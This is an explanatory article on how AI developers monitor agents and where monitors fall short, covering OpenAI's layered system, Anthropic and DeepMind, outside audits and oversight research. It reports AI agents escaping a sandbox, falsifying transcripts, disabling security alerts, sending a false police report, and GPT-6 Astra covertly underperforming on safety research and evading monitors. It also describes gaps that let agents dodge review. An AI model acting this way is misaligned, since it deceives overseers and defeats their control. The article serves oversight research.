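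Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flags. It can read the guarded agent's whole history, find out what a test was for, and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need an intervention and another for behaviour that researchers should study.

For sensitive work, layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before it decides whether to alert a person. These records help because an agent may tamper with its own transcript. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. Henry reports that METR found the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications.

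The system now covers all reinforcement learning, testing and tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Customers get a reduced version of the monitor, which covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers, and promises not to keep some customers' data can limit how much context the monitor receives. In this case, the monitor had to change because of where people use the model, which may itself be identical inside and outside the company.

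### Thirty minutes and thirty hours

OpenAI ran its current monitors on the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the actual break-in. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

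This kind of replay tests the monitors on an incident that the developers already know about. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so a miss would have been alarming, but detecting it is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of incident. Diario TI also reports that no independent party has published a validation of the result. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the warning.

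A real incident in September is better evidence, since nobody knew of it in advance. During a training run, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the sandbox. According to The Tribune, training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

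Eighteen minutes is fast for people, but an agent that acts every five seconds would take 216 actions in that time. A Simplex monitor tests each command before the machine carries it out, while OpenAI's layers review actions the agent has already taken. Those layers can limit the damage from a harmful action and stop the next one, but they can't take back a message the agent has sent.

Alerts also have to reach someone. When OpenAI has paging switched on, urgent alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes. False alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to page people about all traffic around the clock, so it pages them at any hour only about the training of its most advanced models. It pages them about other traffic during working hours, except internal Codex traffic, for which paging is off.

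The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, which would count as other traffic under these rules. If a similar alert came at six on a Friday evening, the page could go unanswered until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. That is about twice the lead found in the replay. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A late reply would then delay the company's work, but the agent would no longer keep running in the meantime.

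### Ninety-nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers then receive 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in eleven is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person would need about 183 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check them all.

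Real volumes are larger. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an earlier OpenAI monitor that reviewed tens of millions of interactions. At the rates above, ten million actions would produce 10,000 false alerts.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. A monitor can therefore catch a harmful action and still fail if the person reading its alerts has stopped taking them seriously. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm, so an agent that checks loan applications needs more attention than one that summarises meetings.

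An investigating agent like OpenAI's layer 2 rejects false alerts before a person sees them. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical agent that passes on 95 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones. It also shows how two kinds of upgrade would affect the original monitor.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
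| Investigating agent added | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| Upgraded agent takes only 10 harmful actions | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Upgrade raises false alarms to 1.5% | 99 | 15,000 | 0.7% |

The investigator saves most of the reviewers' time, but it also raises the number of harmful actions that nobody hears about from one to six. In the third row, a safer agent makes the monitor's alerts less credible, although the monitor is just as accurate as before. Reviewers who see one real case in a hundred may well begin to skim. The last row uses the fifteen-fold rise that Shire and Kim measured for one probe after an ordinary model update.

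### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Diario TI (2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about their internal monitoring by the end of October. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes monitors that review transcripts of internal use after the fact. These monitors run on weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches the training data for cases where a model cheated to earn reward, and Anthropic does not train its models against that monitor.

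Anthropic says that its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it gives no percentage. For some traffic, the monitors check only a random 0.2 per cent of transcripts. If a kind of misbehaviour appeared in 100 of these transcripts, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. The misbehaviour would have to appear in nearly 350 transcripts for the chance to reach one half. Sampling at this rate can reveal common misbehaviour, but it will nearly always miss a single serious act. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models entered real systems without permission were in this lightly sampled traffic.

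Late discovery has been a problem too. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, but the company did not find out until 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal tests.

Google DeepMind published a roadmap on 18 June that treats agents as possible *insider threats*, like employees who might misuse their access. It borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods for attacking computer networks. The roadmap proposes measuring monitoring by how much activity the monitors cover, how much of the harm they detect, and how quickly somebody responds. Separate measures are useful because a company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, OpenAI's monitors might have detected the escape in July, but they did not cover the test in which it happened.

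A DeepMind prototype, which also worked after the fact, reviewed about a million tasks done by coding agents and became the basis for a live monitor on an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of the events it flagged were misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no sign of hostile intent. That is reassuring about the agents, but a person or another system still has to sort the cases. DeepMind expects this work to grow as models become more capable, and warns, in a passage quoted by Srikumar and Nguyen, that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them".

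### What outside reviewers found

The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that the system was set up to review only 75 to 94 per cent of the work done by internal agents using GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being reviewed, and settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. About 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

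Gaps like these limit what better detection can achieve. If harm is spread evenly across the traffic, monitors that cover 75 per cent of it and catch 99 per cent of the harm in that share catch about 74 per cent of all harm. An agent that knew where the gaps were could do worse things there, and improving the reviewing model would not help.

The reviewers tested the system as it existed up to 21 July, before most of the expansion. Diario TI reports that METR first relayed OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every flaw, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

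Anthropic's monitoring had similar weaknesses. In March, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of it. A simple change of settings made the monitors much less likely to see an agent's traffic, and very basic attempts at manipulation fooled them. He also found a bug that left some of the agents' work unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October and again found that monitoring had reduced coverage in some areas and was easy to disable. People were reviewing flagged cases days late. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards. An upgrade is likely to remove those limits, so the finding gives little assurance about Anthropic's next model. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

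More reviews are planned. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its monitoring systems, among other things. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on questions such as whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

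### What an upgrade demands of each layer

The companies do not publish what they have to redo for each new model, but much of it can be inferred from each layer's input.

| Part of the system | What a new model in the agent demands |
|---|---|
| Network logs, paging and the power to pause | Nothing, if the agent can't alter them |
| Sandbox | New tests against the more capable model |
| Investigating agent and comparison with logs | New tests |
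| Reviewing model | New tests, or a redesign if the agent's written reasoning becomes less informative |
| Activation probes | Refitting or a new threshold, then new tests |

The condition in the first row is not trivial. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of a post that OpenAI published in December, mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include the monitoring notices and disabled the security alerts, which had the same effect as sabotage even though the agent apparently meant to follow instructions.

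The reviewing model's place in the table is the most uncertain because the model depends on what agents write in their chains of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would soon leave it with much less confidence in its current monitors. The reviewing model's evidence could therefore get worse even if its code stayed the same.

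OpenAI's monitors have already missed a problem that appeared after such an upgrade. The company's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way. In most of the sessions that first drew attention, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

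The researchers have no evidence that Astra did this strategically. One of them, Marcus Williams, suggests that the model may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, the upgrade seems to have introduced a hazard that the monitor misses, much as more training did with the simulated driver of Terrosi and colleagues.

Reading the chain of thought can mislead a monitor. METR examined an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in which the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it did not, apparently because the model's justifications were persuasive. This is a single incident, but it suggests running some reviews on the actions alone, especially when a new model is better at explaining itself.

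Developers can also weaken a monitor through training. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct, as OpenAI has observed. So when a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example. Some pressure toward hidden faults may remain, because developers who correct each fault a monitor finds will be left with the faults it misses. Williams similarly says that misalignment in Astra may become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, compares such repeated patching to sitting on a time bomb.

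AI companies also upgrade their monitors. OpenAI's monitor in the spring ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. In tests for the October system, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those running on two other models of the same generation, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions to Sol. A monitor that switches to a better model may therefore need new instructions before it performs better. Sol was also one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, so the monitor and the systems it guards can be closely related models with some of the same blind spots.

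OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxes, training and safeguards that block actions. Srikumar and Nguyen argue against relying on such restrictions alone, because they work only against failures that somebody has predicted. Unlike the shields, a monitor that reads whole trajectories can in principle notice a harm that no rule covers. If written reasoning becomes too unreliable for this, OpenAI could monitor activations instead, which is one alternative it is investigating. OpenAI would then depend more on probes, the layer most closely tied to a particular model.

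## Weaker language models checking stronger ones

The models that review OpenAI's agents and the weaker models that Anthropic uses both have to judge what an agent is trying to do. A simple length limit can determine whether one leg of a delivery route is too long, but no short formula can determine an agent's intent. A monitor that judges meaning may need much of the ability of the system it guards, and each upgrade of that system could leave the monitor further behind.

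### Rules, results and hidden aims

How much ability the monitor needs depends on what it has to decide. Suppose a company asks an agent to make some software run faster. The monitor might check whether the agent followed a stated rule, such as "do not open the payroll folder". It might check the result by timing the new version and running it on inputs with known answers. Or it might have to judge whether a day of the agent's work serves the company, since the agent could have misunderstood the request or deliberately left a weakness in the code.

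A monitor can check a rule without understanding the agent's work, and an ordinary program can do this much better than a language model. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) had a model find its way to objects on a grid while obeying a written rule, such as keeping a certain distance from lava. They trained a second language model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether the first was about to make an unsafe move. Its best F1 score was 66 per cent, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. A program with rules drawn from the outcomes of earlier moves scored 99.5. The researchers think the language model scored poorly because it had to answer without reasoning first, so a monitor given time to reason might do better.

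Checking a result requires a good test. Lu describes a verifier that confirms an agent has shut down. Because the agent may have started a program that keeps running after the agent stops, the verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and access permissions that are still valid. It can do this without information about the agent's goals, but it confirms only the conditions it checks. Software rewritten to run faster could likewise pass every test and still contain a deliberate weakness. Finding that weakness takes judgement, so the monitor's own ability matters.

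### Four games against a stronger opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how a monitor's success depends on the *capability gap*, meaning how much weaker it is than the model it guards. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results they calculated Elo scores, the kind that rank chess players. If the monitor's score in a game is *G* and the guarded model's is *H*, the monitor wins with probability

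1/(1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*H* − *G*)/400.

The monitor wins half the time when the two scores are equal. It wins 24 per cent of the time when the guarded model is 200 points ahead, and 9 per cent when the guarded model is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared skill in each game with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected the curve to be flat at both ends, because a model below some minimum ability can't play the game at all and a model above some maximum already plays perfectly.

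They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever says 21 wins. The winning method is to say 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, because the next of these numbers is always within reach, whatever the opponent adds. A program that knows this and moves first always wins, however much the opponent is upgraded, so the simplicity claim holds completely for a task like this one. The language models' results broadly followed the expected curve.

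The four main games have no such simple solution:

| Game | The monitor's task | Did abler guarded models do better? | Did abler monitors do better? | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Yes | Yes, by more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | No | Yes | 51.7% |
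| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | Yes | A little | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping | Hardly | Yes | 9.4% |

The third column matters most for a monitor that stays the same while the guarded model improves. The old monitor would perform about as well as before in Wargames and Debate, though in Debate this is because the two debaters improve together and their gains cancel out. It would do worse in Mafia and Backdoor Code. If a game turned 200 points of general ability into 100 points of skill, an upgrade of that size would cut an evenly matched monitor's chance of winning from 50 to 36 per cent.

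More capable models got more working backdoors past the monitor because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding them. Suppose a weaker model produces 20 working backdoors in 100 attempts and a stronger model produces 60. A monitor that misses a quarter of them would let through 5 from the weaker model and 15 from the stronger one.

The estimates in the last column need more caution. They come from fitted lines that have no upper plateau, rather than from games played at that gap. They also assume the best possible chain of monitors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The success rate in Debate is hardly better than a coin toss.

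In some games, a chain of models, each checking a stronger one, can help a great deal. In one example, each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game, and the monitor would have an 800-point advantage over a guarded model of equal ability. If the guarded model is 800 points abler, that advantage disappears and the monitor succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two checks succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and both succeed 83 per cent of the time. Four or five checks raise the overall success rate to 88 per cent, but further checks lower it because each is another chance to fail. Where the guarded model has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that a single check is best.

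A chain of this kind does not reuse one monitor across upgrades, since each upgrade brings a new one. The experiments also differ greatly from how real agents operate. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, the backdoors would often have been obvious to people, and the models were from early 2025.

### Narrower questions and better evidence

The monitors in these games had little help. A developer can give a monitor a narrower question, more information or more time, which may make up for much of the ability it lacks.

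*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that telling language models what to compare greatly improved their decisions about which cases to block. The experiment tested nine models and varied how much the visible evidence revealed. At the most revealing setting, the evidence contained a plain mismatch of types, and a 20-line program achieved the best possible score. The nine models averaged 60.9 per cent, and the best reached 70. When told what to compare, they scored at least 99.7 per cent. Without that instruction, more capable models showed no sign of doing better, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

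The monitors therefore had the ability but lacked information about what to look for. A developer can specify what a monitor should compare for known hazards, but not for hazards that nobody has thought of.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead give the monitor more information. The monitors they studied sometimes missed harmful actions in an agent's transcript, wholly or in part, or accepted a false harmless explanation for them. The researchers added hints to the transcript that showed where a command came from, whether an action affected security, and whether the task disallowed its effect. The hints improved weak monitors significantly with little extra computation, and almost none of these monitors then missed an attack completely. Because the hints describe commands and their effects, they would probably remain valid for a new model, though a new tool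 might need new hints.

More information can also mislead a monitor. Cui and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker whenever its provisional answer changed, and trained a small monitor to decide when further reasoning was a waste. When the monitor saw all the reasoning, it learned to guess where the model was about to stop anyway and stop it just before. The monitor had to learn to recognize unproductive reasoning when it saw only the successive answers and the number of lines between them, and it then cut up to half of the wasted text.

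When the model on the grid chose an unsafe move, the markers also let the rule-based program replace it with the last safe move the model had considered. The program found such a move in over 80 per cent of these cases, and the model's success rate rose from 46 to 96 per cent. However, the guarded model needed extra training to learn the markers, because asking for them in the prompt did not work. Developers would have to repeat this training for each new model, much as the driving software that supplies safety certificates has to keep producing them in the agreed form.

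Sometimes the best way to judge a hidden aim is to measure its effects. OpenAI's monitors did not flag GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, but the comparison of matched tasks made it measurable. Mowshowitz quotes its further finding that telling the model to be careful widened the difference by half. But to design the comparison, someone first had to suspect that the label "safety research" affected the model's work.

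### One score and one threshold

A simple monitor can also check an answer while the model writes it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model, the *verifier*, to score the text after every step. The monitor stops the answer as soon as a score falls below a threshold. An earlier method, e-valuator, analyses the whole history of scores.

The threshold is hard to set. A developer who tests one on 1,000 safe answers and counts 200 false alarms can't be sure of a 20 per cent rate on new answers, because the sample may have been a lucky one. The method therefore adds a small margin. In its simplest form, the developer adds one imaginary false alarm to the count, so at most 199 real ones are acceptable. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the ones in the sample, and after an upgrade they may not.

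*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of this work, reports a test in which a verifier with 7 billion parameters checked solutions to mathematics problems, with the false-alarm limit at 20 per cent. The verifier detected about 80 per cent of the wrong solutions by a small Mistral model and about 75 per cent of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much better at mathematics. This small drop is good evidence that a weak monitor can still detect a stronger model's honest mistakes, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that a model tries to hide.

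An upgrade can instead increase false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold to limit misses, the monitor stopped more correct answers by Claude than by Mistral. Results also vary by kind of harm. The monitor caught 99.5 per cent of one set of harmful conversations but only 32 per cent of another, where e-valuator caught 54 per cent.

A limit of 20 per cent would also be far too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors ranked harmful cases well but gave no useful first alert at low false-alarm rates.

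### What written reasoning adds

Weak monitors rely heavily on an agent's written reasoning because it can make the agent's intent easy to judge. For example, the agent may write "this test will fail, so I'll delete it", which the monitor only has to read. If the monitor sees only the finished code, it has to work out what every line does, which may take as much skill as writing the code.

Written reasoning helps human investigators too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

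However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that ordinary training shapes the model's reasoning to help it reach a good answer, not to help a monitor. A monitor can use the reasoning text only if it still contains the information the monitor needs, in a usable form. An upgrade that changes the training can remove this information without making the answers worse.

Developers can measure the change. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. In these tests, a separate monitor reads a model's reasoning, without its final answer, and has to predict something about the model's behaviour. In one type of test, researchers ask the model the same question with and without an added influence, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the influence affected the answer. In other tests, the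 monitor has to judge whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to solve the problem, or predict some property of the answer.

One common score multiplies the share of cases the monitor flags, out of those it should flag, by the share it clears, out of those it should clear. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the first group and clears 80 per cent of the second scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags each case at random with a probability of one half scores 0.25.

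The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how to use these tests to study whether a monitor can be reused. It uses the same monitor for every model it tests, so any difference in score comes from the guarded model. On the tests for solution steps, the new model, Beam, did as well as an existing model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A new model can therefore give a monitor as much to read as an existing one does.

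### The upgrade to GPT-6 Astra

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on both, a good sign for monitors that read this reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper published that July, had warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way was fragile, because training could teach them to hide their reasoning and new designs could let them do more of it in internal numbers that nobody can read.

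GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of an upgrade that reduced how much a model's reasoning reveals to monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors catching it, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

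Astra also has more control over what it writes. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that whether such control makes a model harder to monitor depends on the kind of control and on the monitoring test.

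OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but these tasks may not be trivial. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates the length of the tasks that Astra can complete 50% of the time without writing any reasoning, measured by how long they would take a person. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

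Most of the alarming results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran simulated attacks, and Financial Express does not report any such instruction in those. In the Institute's simulations, Astra's reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of its task before it went beyond them, and a monitor could have used that evidence.

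OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, and OpenAI's other tests support that explanation. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. He adds that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects that to change.

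The cause is disputed. Infobae reports that The Information, a technology news site, claimed OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that increases its ability but hides its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report confused and gave no details.

Developers may be able to reverse such a loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its final output in its reasoning. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor. The method substantially restored monitors' ability to detect problems in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Nobody has shown that it works on a model like Astra. If it does, a weak monitor could keep working after an upgrade, but only because the developers had trained the new model to remain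 readable.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor as able as the guarded model can still fail if the two have the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. So the measure compares the agreement observed, *o*, with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, *e*:

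similarity = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so *e*, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.82. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 910 questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They then share 55 mistakes instead of 10, so if one model monitored the other by relying on its own answers, it would miss 55 of the other's 100 errors. The full measure, called CAPA, also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

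Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, and controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A monitor with this bias will miss some mistakes because they resemble its own.

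In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't directly measure how often two models would overlook the same harmful action. Still, it suggests that upgrading a monitor to keep pace with the model it guards may make their mistakes more alike, even as it narrows the capability gap.

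A weaker model can get things right that a stronger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues used small models to label training examples for larger ones, and the larger models improved more when the small and large models had made different mistakes at the start. This is a reason to keep an older or unrelated monitor alongside a new one.

As with the two sensing subsystems in a car, a second monitor helps more when the two share fewer misses. But stopping the agent whenever either monitor raises an alarm can nearly double the false alarms.

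Lu recommends supervisors that differ in what they examine as well as in which model they use. In one of Lu's examples, an agent uploads a message to a shared software service, and the upload creates a channel to other agents that are supposed to work separately. A supervisor that checks permissions might allow the upload, while one that looks for effects on other agents could flag it. Extra supervisors use computing power and people's time and add delay, so developers have to decide which actions need them.

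A monitor with a different internal design may still make mistakes similar to those of other language models. Goel and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this with Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model architecture. A second monitor that works from other evidence, such as network logs, would probably add more than another language model that reads the same transcript.
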